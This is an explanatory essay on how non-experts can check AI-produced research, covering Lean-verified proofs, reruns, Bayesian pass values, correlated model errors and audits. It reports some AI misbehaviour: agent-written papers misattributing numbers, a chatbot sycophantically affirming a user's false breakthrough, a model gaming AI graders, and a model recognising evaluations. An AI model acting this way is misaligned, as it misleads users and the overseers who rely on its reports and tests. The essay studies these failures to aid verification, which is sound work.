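Bastounis and his co-authors agree that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. The mismatch matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse that bound, though not to someone who only needs the theorem. Bastounis and his co-authors also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in written mathematics. This worst-case result does not estimate how often AI translations go wrong in practice.

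### The checks on the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that the important zeros of the zeta function all lie on a single line. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that this gives the best possible control over how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. The hypothesis was well suited to a formal check because its formal statement was older than the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reported, twenty months before Alpöge's announcement, that the statement was in Mathlib, so nobody had written it to suit his argument.

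Alpöge released 175,187 files on November 20, 2026, without a conventional paper. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that a written version would have run to more than 250,000 pages. The online guide *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that two independent kernels had accepted the complete proof by 23:51 UTC the same day.

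The next day the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib certified the result, working through four questions that Buzzard had published on November 12. The first was whether the formal statement is right, and experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted it. The second was whether the code compiles. Dozens of people reported that it did and that they got the same raw proof file.

The third question was whether the code proves that particular statement. Volunteers wrote a fresh file that contained only the hypothesis and imported only Mathlib, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. The last question was whether the proof is valid or the code tricks the kernel into accepting it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that Lean's kernel, con-leche and several checkers written in other programming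 languages all accepted the raw proof. The volunteers ran these programs on an inert copy, which malicious code in the original files could not reach.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own check on the university's computers. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), he reports that every file compiled, that the main theorems used only the three standard axioms, and that nanoda found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations they rest on. He used Anthropic's Claude Code only to operate the checkers. He published his scripts, so anyone who distrusts Claude can run them without it.

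On November 25 a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original, appeared in lsernau's repository *grh-lean*. It also passed Rubinstein's checks. More people can check a shorter proof. When Buzzard tried to compile the Fermat proof, his computer ran out of memory, and he had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores.

A layperson can rely on the Riemann result without trusting Alpöge, Anthropic or Claude. The result would be wrong only if experts had misread a short, much-studied statement, or if many people using different programs had all missed the same error. Understanding the proof will take longer. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by November 22 and still relied on thirteen hypotheses not proved outright there.

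### Recomputing an answer

Anyone can check some results by direct computation, without a proof assistant. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is an explicit formula that turns three numbers into three others. A program can expand the formula's Jacobian determinant to check that it is constant, then confirm that two different inputs give the same output. Liu reports that a formal check in Isabelle followed within a day. The August announcement of the Hadamard matrix of order 668 included matrices for all twelve sizes below 2,000 for which none had been known, and one short program can test them all.

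Recomputing works so well here because each claim concerns a specific object. It establishes much less when the claim is general. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A buyer who tried only the first forty cases might think the pattern proved. Eigner and his co-authors would reserve "proved" for a general proof or an exact certificate, and would call a test like this "checked on examples". A non-expert can usefully ask an AI company which description applies to its result.

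### Rerunning the code

Most empirical research consists of a data set, some code and a paper that reports what the code produced. If researchers share the data and code, anyone with suitable software can run the code again. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) shows why rerunning the code is less reassuring than it seems when an AI agent wrote the paper.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues used a public benchmark in which nine AI agents each wrote follow-ups to fifteen recent papers, in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. An AI judge examined the 135 resulting papers for integrity and passed 21. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, had 11 of its 15 papers pass, but the judge was also GPT-6 Astra. Six of the nine agents had no papers pass. Because commentators on such results tend to assume that agents make numbers up, the researchers looked for the source of each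 number in the agents' own files.

Two annotators labeled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors, 158 could be traced to the experiment the paper described, and 53 lacked proper support. Of those 53, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to something else. The other six were not in the files, and some of those were quoted from earlier papers or calculated by the agent while writing. After adjustment for how the sample was drawn, misattribution accounted for 81% of the unsupported numbers.

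The papers mislabeled numbers in several ways. One reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but that was the score of the baseline the method was meant to improve on. Another reported a standard deviation as an average error. A third reported the result of a single run as the mean of three. In one case, a multiplier of 1.57 was presented as a measure of extra quantum operations, but the only matching line recorded that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

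Rerunning the code would not reveal any of these mistakes. It would produce 0.9992 again, still for the baseline. Someone would have to compare each number in the paper with the right line of the output. Searching the output for the number does not help, since in this study a search accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. If the agent's code inserts numbers into the paper automatically, a rerun could repeat the mistake.

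A rerun can reveal missing files, code that crashes, results that change from run to run, and numbers that the code never produces. A person who compares the new logs with the paper can catch more. The judge found one paper that claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another that claimed ten repetitions when there had been nine.

Even a careful comparison can miss other errors. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI for Auto-Research* that an AI system's code can run perfectly while implementing the wrong algorithm. Rerunning code on faulty data gives the same faulty answer, and a rerun does not show how many experiments an agent tried but did not report.

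Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that traces numbers automatically without using AI. For each number in a paper, it finds matching values in the result files and scores each match by how many words its label shares with the sentence around the number. It then repeats the search with up to ten slightly altered values, and certifies the original only if its score is high enough and higher than the score of every altered value. One paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits, and the checker found 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". A reported accuracy of 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the highest-scoring one was a configuration setting, and the checker did not certify the number.

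It certified 85 of the labeled numbers, and the annotators had judged 78 of those traceable, a precision of 92%. On papers set aside for a final test, the count was 27 of 29. The weakness is coverage, because the checker certified only about 23% of all the numerical claims. A number that fails to win approval is not thereby suspect: in the final test, 19 of the 31 uncertified numbers turned out to be traceable as well. (An AI verifier recognized far more of the traceable numbers but accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones.)

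The study covers a single benchmark, and both annotators belonged to the research team, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other fields. A non-expert can still use the main finding by asking which run produced a given number in an AI-written report. A good answer shows that the number is genuine, but not that the experiment was good. Rerunning an experiment should rarely take long, since the agents' complete runs, including writing, had median lengths between 1.3 and 19.5 hours.

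### Repeating the study

In an independent replication, a second team writes its own code and, where it can, collects its own data. If it gets the same result, a bug in the first team's program or a fluke in the first team's sample is unlikely to explain it. The results of a replication can differ greatly from those of a rerun. In 2015 a group of psychologists reported repeating 100 published studies. Statistically significant effects appeared in 97% of the originals but only 36% of the repetitions. A failed repetition does not prove the original wrong, since the second study may have been too small or subtly different, but chance alone cannot explain a gap that large.

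Independent checks are hard to get when AI does the research. Two agents built on the same model may misread a question in the same way, and their agreement would then add nothing. Eigner and his co-authors warn that even programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same cases. The charity would learn more from a hospital's own patient records than from a second AI company's analysis of the records the first company used.

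### Testing in the laboratory

A computer can predict far more crystals than anyone can make. In November 2023, Amil Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that their system, GNoME, had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, of which they called about 380,000 stable. "Stable" meant that, according to an approximate calculation at absolute zero, the crystal could not lower its energy by breaking down into other compounds. The calculation does not show how to make the crystal or whether it would be useful.

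Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the stable structures by the time the paper appeared, about one in 500. Nobody had tried to make most of the others, so this fraction is not a success rate. The matches show that the method can identify real crystals, but not whether the rest can be made.

The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the list and published a critique in 2024. They found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were obvious variations on known compounds, and many contained scarce radioactive elements that manufacturers would not want to use. They also objected to calling compounds "materials" when they had no demonstrated use. Their critique is mostly about what DeepMind could fairly claim to have discovered, and it does not undermine the energy calculations.

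Making a substance does not prove that it is new either. Also in November 2023, a team in Berkeley announced that a robotic laboratory had produced 41 new compounds in 17 days. Josh Leeman and colleagues re-examined the X-ray measurements and concluded in 2024 that the software had misidentified the powders and that none of the compounds was new. They argued that in about two-thirds of the cases the robot had probably made a known compound whose atoms were arranged in a less orderly way than the prediction required. A non-expert could not have spotted the error by looking at the same X-ray patterns.

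For the charity, a laboratory test might show that a drug blocks a certain protein in a dish of cells. That result would make the hypothesis more plausible, but it would not show that a safe dose reaches the right organ in a patient, or that blocking the protein changes the course of the disease.

### Clinical trials

The trustees want to know whether the drug helps patients, and only a trial in patients can test that. In a randomized trial, researchers assign patients at random to receive either the drug or a comparison, which is a placebo or the usual treatment. The two groups should then be alike on average in everything except the drug, including how many patients would have improved anyway, so a clear difference in how they fare is good evidence that the drug caused it. A trial takes years because researchers have to obtain approval, find enough patients, which is harder for a rare disease,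 and wait for the disease to run its course.

Small trials cannot rule out a substantial risk of harm. If 60 patients take a drug and none has a particular serious side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. A six-month trial cannot show what happens after five years, and a drug that helps adults may not help children.

A trial can also give a false pass, which means accepting something wrong. Researchers commonly call a result significant if a useless drug would produce a difference that large by chance less than 5% of the time, and half of those differences make the drug look helpful. If all 40 of the charity's hypotheses were wrong and it could afford a trial of each, it should expect one of the drugs to appear to work. A second trial of that drug would repeat the mistake only about one time in 40.

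## How a non-expert can test a result

The charity cannot pay for 40 clinical trials, so its trustees need a way to decide which hypotheses deserve one. Chatbots have badly misled people who asked about their own ideas, though asking one is the easiest option.

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a recruiter who lives near Toronto, spent three weeks talking to ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. He asked it for a reality check more than 50 times, and it kept reassuring him. He stopped believing it when he described the theory to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which answered that the chance of its being real was close to zero (New York Times, *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral*, August 2025).

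Such cases prompted a post on the forum LessWrong, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025). It lists warning signs: a chatbot has confirmed the breakthrough in a long conversation, the person has never published peer-reviewed research in the area, and the idea mixes several fields under words such as "quantum", "fractal" or "emergent". It then proposes three steps.

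The first step is to give a written account of the idea to a leading AI model that has no memory of the earlier conversations. The suggested prompt asks for a critical analysis and doesn't reveal that the work is the user's own, because models tend to praise what a user has made. Users should decide how much weight to give the answer before they see it, and should not take a critical answer back to the first chatbot, which will probably explain it away. The second step is to state a specific, quantitative hypothesis, publicly register its predictions, and run an experiment that could refute it. After both steps, users should write the shortest possible account of the idea and ask scientists for feedback.

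### Which of these tests still work

Of the tests a non-expert can use, looking for warning signs has lost the most reliability. AI has helped to settle several famous conjectures in 2026, so a claim to have proved one with AI's help is no longer obviously absurd. Checking for odd vocabulary catches only crude cases, and the charity's 40 documents read like ordinary medical papers.

Asking a fresh model still works for its original purpose of exposing ideas that survived only because a chatbot kept agreeing with its user, and models have become much better at finding mathematical errors since 2025. But the charity can learn less from a fresh model's approval, because an AI system wrote the hypotheses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is good at producing whatever an AI grader will score highly. This is one commentator's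 impression, but if it is right, a second AI could approve a hypothesis because of how the first AI wrote it.

The experiment is still as useful a test as when the post was written, because its outcome doesn't depend on any model's opinion. The post concedes that this step doesn't quite apply to pure mathematics, where a formal proof can now take its place. One commenter objected that plenty of good science starts without a hypothesis or an experiment, and preferred to ask whether the person knows the current state of the field. eggsyntax agreed with most of this but kept the strict rule, arguing that readers fooled by a chatbot would all assume they were exceptions. The strict rule also suits buyers such as the trustees, who have to decide what to fund but don't have to define science.

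Another commenter recommended asking an AI for related work. This tests novelty better than asking it whether an idea is new, because the trustees or a librarian can look up any earlier paper the AI names. If the AI finds nothing, the idea may still be old.

### The pass value

Suppose the trustees give all 40 hypotheses to a second AI system and it passes nine of them. They then need the pass value, which is the probability that a hypothesis is right given that it passed.

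If the hit rate is 5%, 2 of the 40 hypotheses are sound and 38 are not. If the check passes 80% of sound hypotheses and 20% of unsound ones, it will pass on average 1.6 of the 2 sound hypotheses and 7.6 of the 38 unsound ones. Sound hypotheses therefore make up 1.6 of every 9.2 passes, a pass value of about 17%. The pass value is this low because unsound hypotheses far outnumber sound ones. A salesperson could truthfully call this check 80% accurate, and a trustee who heard that might wrongly expect four out of five passes to be sound.

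The same calculation works for any check. Let h be the hit rate, r the chance that the check passes a right output, and f the chance that it passes a wrong one. A share h × r of all outputs are right and pass, while a share (1 − h) × f are wrong and pass. Dividing the right passes by all the passes gives Bayes' rule:

```
pass value = (h × r) / (h × r + (1 − h) × f)
```

If the hit rate were 50% instead of 5%, the same check would have a pass value of 80%. At a 5% hit rate, its pass value would rise to only 21% if it never rejected a sound hypothesis, but to 30% if its false pass rate were instead cut from 20% to 10%. So the trustees should ask how often a check passes wrong work. Sellers are less likely to advertise that figure than how often the check recognizes good work.

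The check is more useful for rejecting hypotheses. It rejects about 31 of the 40, and each rejected hypothesis has about a 1.3% chance of being sound. However, it also rejects one in five sound hypotheses.

The charity doesn't know its hit rate, so the 5% is an assumption. In Google DeepMind's study of the Erdős problems, Aletheia's verifier had passed every answer that the mathematicians graded. The verifier's pass value was therefore 31.5% for the claim "this proof is correct" and 6.5% for the claim "this answers Erdős's question". Newer systems are much better at proofs, but a check's pass value can still be much higher for one claim than for another.

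### What a second check adds

A second check can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's, meaning that an unsound hypothesis is no more likely to pass the second check if it passed the first. The table shows how the charity's 40 hypotheses fare under different pairs of checks. Each check passes 80% of sound hypotheses and 20% of unsound ones.

| Checks passed | Sound ones left | Unsound ones left | Pass value |
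|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 38 | 5% |
| One | 1.6 | 7.6 | 17% |
| Two, with independent errors | 1.28 | 1.52 | 46% |
| Two, where the second repeats the first's verdict half the time | 1.44 | 4.56 | 24% |
| Two, where the second shares all the first's errors | 1.6 | 7.6 | 17% |

Before any check, the odds that a given hypothesis is sound are 1 to 19. Each independent pass multiplies the odds by r/f, here 4, so they become 4 to 19 after one pass and 16 to 19 after two. A third pass would make them 64 to 19, a probability of 77%, and five passes would give 98%. But only a third of the sound hypotheses would pass all five checks, so on average the charity would finish with fewer than one sound hypothesis.

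A second check that makes all the same errors as the first adds nothing, however confident its verdict. Even if the second system repeats the first's verdict half the time and otherwise judges independently, the pass value rises only to 24%, an increase less than a quarter as large as a fully independent check would give.

AI models often make the same errors. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues that evaluated more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question, they would have agreed a third of the time. Some agreement is expected because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others, but this also makes a model more likely to miss another model's error when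 checking its answer. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had made them, so using another company's model is not enough to make a check independent.

These figures come from test questions, so the 60% may not apply to drug hypotheses. They do suggest using a second check of a different kind from the first. If an AI has already read the hypotheses, the charity will probably learn more from a pharmacist who looks up the safe doses than from another AI.

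### When papers copy the same AI

Trustees might also ask an AI to summarize what the medical literature says about a drug. Dozens of papers by different teams would look like independent checks even if many of them took their answer from the same AI. Kuhle, an economist at Corvinus University of Budapest, works out the consequences.

In his model, a large number of papers address a yes-or-no question, and a summary reports the majority answer. Some papers are careful and independent, and each of them is right with probability q, which is above one half. The rest repeat one AI's answer, so they are all right or all wrong together. The majority is right whenever the AI is right. If the AI is wrong, only a fraction q of the careful papers are correct, and the majority is right only if these outnumber all the other papers.

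Suppose there are 1,000 papers, and q, the share of careful papers that are right, is 80%. If 300 papers copy a wrong AI, 700 are careful and 560 of those are right, so correct papers outnumber wrong ones by 560 to 440. If 400 copy it, only 480 papers are right, and the summary repeats the AI's error. In general, if s is the share of papers that copy the AI, the correct share is (1 − s) × q. This exceeds one half only if s is below 1 − 1/(2q), which is 37.5% when q is 80%. The threshold falls to about 17% when q is 60%, and it never exceeds 50%.

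Above the threshold, the summary is right exactly as often as the AI is. Adding papers doesn't make it more accurate if the proportions stay the same. When the summary is wrong, everyone who reads it gets the same error.

The threshold falls further if the AI also decides which papers to publish and favors those that agree with it. With q at 80%, the threshold drops from 37.5% to about 17% if the AI accepts every paper that agrees with its answer but only half of those that disagree. If it accepts fewer than a quarter of the papers that disagree, the summary repeats the AI's answer even if nobody copied it. Kuhle suggests basing summaries on unrefereed preprints, which restores the original threshold but can't raise it further.

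The threshold comes from Kuhle's mathematical model, and nobody has measured how close any real literature is to it. A good summary weighs the evidence in each paper instead of counting votes, which could protect it, but a summary that leans toward the AI's own answer will fail sooner. Many papers use AI without copying its conclusions. If 60% of papers use the AI but only half of those adopt its answer, the effective share is 30%, below the model's threshold of 37.5%.

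The trustees can apply the idea without estimating q. If they read in a summary that 20 papers support a drug, they can ask how many report newly collected data. Three papers with new data are better evidence than 17 whose arguments were developed from the same earlier work with the help of the same model.

### How well AI judges research

The 80% and 20% in the charity's example are invented. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship program, is the best source for a real measurement of how well AI judges research ideas. It tests whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

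An AI model wrote 135 proposals. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher had scored them at least two points apart and felt strongly confident after the discussion. This left 92 pairs, each with a preferred proposal.

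Random guessing would pick the preferred proposal half the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, and the lowest score was about 41%, which could be due to chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would score 77%, based on how often the labels matched scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. On the 50 pairs where one such researcher had scored both proposals, the scores matched the labels 83% of the time.

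Newer models have not closed the gap. Sarah Wang reran the benchmark in November 2026 (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). Two newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the models' ranking means little. The more informative result is that so many strong models score near 50%.

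When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of the two proposals, some models changed their stated probabilities by as much as 25 points. A layperson can run the same test on any AI judge by asking again with the order reversed and ignoring the verdict if it flips. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. On the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%.

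The 77% figure overstates the strength of the human side of the comparison. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. In 17% of the disagreements, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 23% they had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work. A commenter on the *TASTE* post on LessWrong estimated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 had used little text for its reasoning and apparently couldn't search the web. More fundamentally, the benchmark measures agreement with experts, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones produced useful results.

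Even so, the result should worry a buyer who plans to let an AI choose. A check that passed 60% of sound hypotheses and 40% of unsound ones would raise the charity's pass value from 5% to about 7%. This estimate is rough, because picking the better of two proposals is a different task from passing or failing one.

### AI does better when it can measure the result

AI systems do much better when they can measure whether an idea worked. In August 2026, the same month as the TASTE study, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. Their AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten measurable faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents succeeded, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

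*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) reports a similar result for AI research in general. In this benchmark, a model designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs the experiments. On eight open-ended tasks, the best human attempts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much experimental computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run by the model cost about a thirtieth as much as one by a human expert.

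Feedback probably explains the contrast with TASTE. An agent that can measure deception in a small model can try an idea, see the score and try another, so it doesn't need to know in advance which idea is good. A judge of proposals can't revise its choice after seeing a score. Kong and colleagues, who surveyed research up to June 2026, similarly conclude that AI is strongest on structured tasks that someone can check from outside, and that AI reviews of papers can read well and still be too lenient.

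A measurable task is also safer to buy. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) notes that people can delegate such tasks even to an AI they don't trust, because anyone can measure how well it did. But people still have to choose what to measure, and some questions are hard to reduce to a number, such as whether a safety method will keep working on smarter models. The August study has that limit, since its agents worked on small models. The charity faces the same difficulty, because an AI could search effectively for a drug that lowers some level in the blood, yet patients might feel no better.

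### Questions with known answers

Buyers can also measure a check's error rates themselves by mixing in questions whose answers they already know. Suppose a doctor gives the charity a list of 20 drugs that careful trials have shown to be useless against some disease. The charity has each one written up in the same format as the 40 real hypotheses, shuffles them together, and asks the checking AI to pass or fail each of the 60. If it passes 4 of the 20 useless drugs, its rate of false passes is probably near 20%. Adding drugs known to work would show how often it passes correct answers. Buyers can test the system that produces the research in the same way, by giving it solved problems along with the unsolved ones.

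With only 20 questions, a check that correctly rejected all of them could still have a false-pass rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. If it did, and it still passed 80% of sound hypotheses, its pass value on the charity's hypotheses would be only 23%.

A greater weakness is that the AI may have the answers too. Reports of failed trials are public, and a model that has memorized them will reject those drugs even if it is bad at judging new ones. The best questions therefore have answers that nobody has published. First Proof uses math problems chosen this way. The charity could ask a research hospital for results awaiting publication and turn off the AI's web access.

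The planted questions must also resemble the real ones. A drug that reached a trial once looked promising to specialists, whereas many of the charity's hypotheses may rest on a misread citation. The doctor could test whether the check catches such mistakes by inserting one into a sound document.

Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Transformer, a newsletter about AI, reported after the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 that the model often recognizes when someone is evaluating it. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access, concluded that this made its tests much less useful. Those tests concerned safety, and there is less reason to expect a model to act differently on a question about drugs. Still, the charity should make the planted questions indistinguishable from the real ones and not tell the seller about them.

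### Predictions fixed in advance

If the AI company fixes its prediction in advance, the trustees don't need to know the answer themselves because they can wait for the result. Suppose one hypothesis concerns a common blood-pressure drug that some of the charity's patients already take. Before anyone opens a hospital's records, the company writes down its prediction that these patients will have had at least 30% fewer hospital stays than similar patients on other blood-pressure drugs, and exactly how it will make the comparison. It files both with a public registry. The LessWrong post recommends OSF, which is free. An accountant can check afterwards whether the number came out as predicted.

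The date matters because researchers can analyze the same records in many ways. They can count hospital stays or deaths, include or leave out the oldest patients, and start the clock at diagnosis or at the first dose. If a drug does nothing and someone tries 20 independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance that at least one looks significant is 64%. An AI agent can run 20 analyses in minutes and report the best, but a registered plan allows only one.

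A prediction can come true even if the hypothesis behind it is false. Perhaps doctors prescribe that drug to healthier patients, who would have stayed out of the hospital anyway. A prediction can also be too safe. "Some patients will improve" is nearly certain to come true for any disease that comes and goes, whether or not the drug works. The trustees can ask the company or a doctor what someone who thought the hypothesis was false would have predicted. If that person would have predicted the same result, the test provides no evidence for the hypothesis.

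The trustees must also count all the predictions. A company that registers 40 and reports only the two that came true has shown very little. Some hypotheses lead to no prediction that anyone can test soon, because no patient has yet taken the drug.

### An expert audit of a random sample

A buyer who receives thousands of outputs can pay an expert to examine some of them thoroughly. General test scores are a poor substitute. Epoch AI, a research organization, gave some of its real work to six models, including the two at the top of its index of AI capabilities. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

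Suppose an expert examines 60 outputs chosen at random from a large collection and finds no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^60, which is slightly under 5% when p is 5%. The buyer can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than about 5%. After n clean results, the limit is about 3 divided by n, so getting it down to 1% takes about 300 clean results. If the expert finds 3 errors in the 60, the best estimate is 5%, but the true rate could be as high as 12%.

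The buyer has to draw the sample from everything the system delivered, using a random-number generator. A seller who picks the 60 will pick good ones, perhaps without meaning to. The result holds only for the collection the sample came from. If the company changes its model, or the charity moves to another disease, the audit has to start again. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges a related limit of the company's own safety tests: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

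Experts also miss errors. If the auditor notices only 70% of them, finding none in 60 outputs is consistent with an error rate of up to about 7%. Experts may be much less reliable on questions of judgment, as the 53% agreement among safety researchers suggests. It helps to ask the auditor about matters of fact, such as whether each cited paper supports the sentence that cites it, and to have a second expert repeat part of the work without seeing the first one's answers.

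For the charity, a more basic limitation of an audit is that it is poorly suited to finding a few right outputs among many wrong ones, though it works well for confirming that most are right. If 2 of the 40 hypotheses are sound and an expert examines 10 at random, there is a 56% chance that the sample contains neither. Ten failures would show that the hit rate is low, but at the same 95% confidence, as many as 9 of the 40 could still be sound. With so few documents, the trustees would do better to shorten the list using cheap checks with independent errors, then pay the expert to read everything that is left.

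## When to use, check or ignore a result

Cheap checks can raise the probability that one of the charity's hypotheses is sound from 5% to 17% or 46%, but the trustees still have to decide at each probability whether to use the hypothesis, check it further or ignore it. Their decision depends on what a sound hypothesis is worth, how much harm an unsound one would do, and what the next check costs.

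### The hypothesis box

In *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a black box that produces a scientific hypothesis whenever someone presses a button. Half are false, and half are true and as important as relativity. Alexander thinks the box would quickly become the most valuable object in the world, and guesses that it would even if only 10% or 1% of its hypotheses were true. Even 0.1% "seems pretty good" to him.

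The box is worth using as long as its hit rate h is above c/V, where c is the cost of testing one hypothesis and V is the value of a true one. To find one true hypothesis, the box's owner has to test 2 on average at a hit rate of 50%, 100 at 1%, and 1,000 at 0.1%. Each true hypothesis therefore costs c/h on average, which has to be less than V.

Suppose a true hypothesis is worth $1 billion. If a test costs $10,000, the box is worth using if its hit rate is above 0.001%, or one in 100,000. If the only adequate test is a $20 million clinical trial, the hit rate must be above 2%. A box with a hit rate of 1% would therefore be worth using in the first case but not in the second.

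The time needed to test hypotheses also limits the box's owner. If the box has a hit rate of 0.1%, a laboratory that can run 1,000 tests a year will get about one true hypothesis a year, however many hypotheses the box produces. Raising the hit rate to 1% would increase that to about ten a year, but a faster box would not increase it at all.

Alexander is writing about human thinkers, and he recommends judging them by their best ideas because he considers having an original idea "much harder than judging ideas is". Isaac Newton, for example, explained gravity and also searched the Bible for codes, and physicists could use the first idea and ignore the second. The charity has the opposite problem, since it can buy ideas for $1,250 each but can't judge them. Alexander makes an exception for people who don't trust their ability to tell when someone is wrong, and says they should choose a source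 with a reliable record. He also concedes that 99 stupid ideas from one source should make a reader more suspicious of the hundredth. A commenter added that a bad source can disrupt a reader's thinking for a long time, and Alexander replied that he wished he had included more warnings.

### Ignore, check or trust

The owner of the box tests every hypothesis before using it. Most readers of research also use some results without checking them, and Kuhle, whose model of AI summaries appeared in the last section, works out when they should. In his model, a right result is worth V to a reader who uses it, a wrong one does damage D, and a check costs c and never makes a mistake. Let p be the probability that the result is right. The reader's average gain from each choice is then:

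```
ignore:  0
check:   p × V − c
trust:   p × V − (1 − p) × D
```

A reader who checks always spends c, but uses the result only if it is right, so checking is better than ignoring when p is above c/V, the same limit as for the box. Checking is better than trusting when the damage it prevents on average, (1 − p) × D, is more than c, that is, when p is below 1 − c/D. So the reader should ignore a result if p is below c/V, trust it if p is above 1 − c/D, and check it in between.

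With V = 1, D = 2 and c = 0.2, the limits are 20% and 90%. The table shows the average gain below, between and above these limits.

| Chance the result is right | Ignore | Check | Trust | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | −0.1 | −1.7 | Ignore |
| 50% | 0 | 0.3 | −0.5 | Check |
| 95% | 0 | 0.75 | 0.85 | Trust |

If the cost of a check doubles to 0.4, the reader should check only results with a 40% to 80% chance of being right. At 0.6, the range narrows to 60% to 70%. As the cost rises, the reader ignores some results and trusts others that would have been worth checking at a lower cost. The two limits meet when c equals VD/(V + D), which is 2/3 in this example. At that cost or above, no result is worth checking, so the reader trusts anything with at least a two-thirds chance of being right and ignores the rest.

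The right choice also depends on how the reader will use the result. A researcher looking for ideas may waste only an afternoon on a wrong one. If D is 0.1 instead of 2, a check that costs 0.2 is never worthwhile, and any idea with more than about a 9% chance of being right is worth trying. A hospital can do far more damage by giving patients the wrong drug, so it should use very few results without checking them.

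Suppose a sound hypothesis is worth $2 million to the charity's patients, and acting on an unsound one would do $10 million of damage. A $50,000 analysis of hospital records is worth buying if the hypothesis has between a 2.5% and a 99.5% chance of being sound. All 40 hypotheses qualify at a 5% hit rate, but none would at 1%. A $1 million trial is worth buying only if the chance is between 50% and 90%. A hypothesis that has passed two independent checks has a 46% chance of being sound, slightly too low for the trial. Passing a third would raise it to 77% and justify the trial. Cheap checks should therefore come first, because they are worth buying even for unlikely hypotheses and they identify the few that deserve an expensive one.

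### When writing gets cheaper

Kuhle then extends the rule from one reader to a whole field. He assumes the field has a fixed amount of attention for checking and every check uses the same amount. Authors benefit from each paper they write, for example when they apply for jobs, and benefit more if readers use it. If writing a paper takes half as much effort, an author whose papers get the same reception writes twice as many.

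As papers multiply, the field can still check only as many as before. Each check takes no longer, but a reader who checks one paper gives up the chance to check another that may be more promising. In Kuhle's model, the value of that lost chance rises with the number of papers.

Readers in the model know each author's reputation, which Kuhle defines as the probability that a paper by that author is correct. As the cost of checking rises, readers ignore more of the authors with low reputations and use more papers by authors with high reputations without checking them. The table shows the results for the settings in Kuhle's charts. V is 1 and D is 2, reputations are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and an author's benefit from a paper doubles if readers use it. 100% is the lowest writing cost at which readers can still check everything.

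| Cost of writing a paper | Cost of a check | Reputations that readers check | Share of papers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | All | 100% |
| 72% | 0.2 | 20% to 90% | 73% |
| 43% | 0.4 | 40% to 80% | 44% |
| 11% | 0.6 | 60% to 70% | 12% |
| 1% | 0.66 | 66% to 67% | 1% |

In the last row, the field produces about 80 times as many papers as in the first but checks the same number. Readers now decide which papers to use almost entirely by who wrote them, so nobody reads a correct proof by an unknown author or catches a famous author's mistake. About one in six of the papers they use is wrong, whereas none was wrong when they checked everything.

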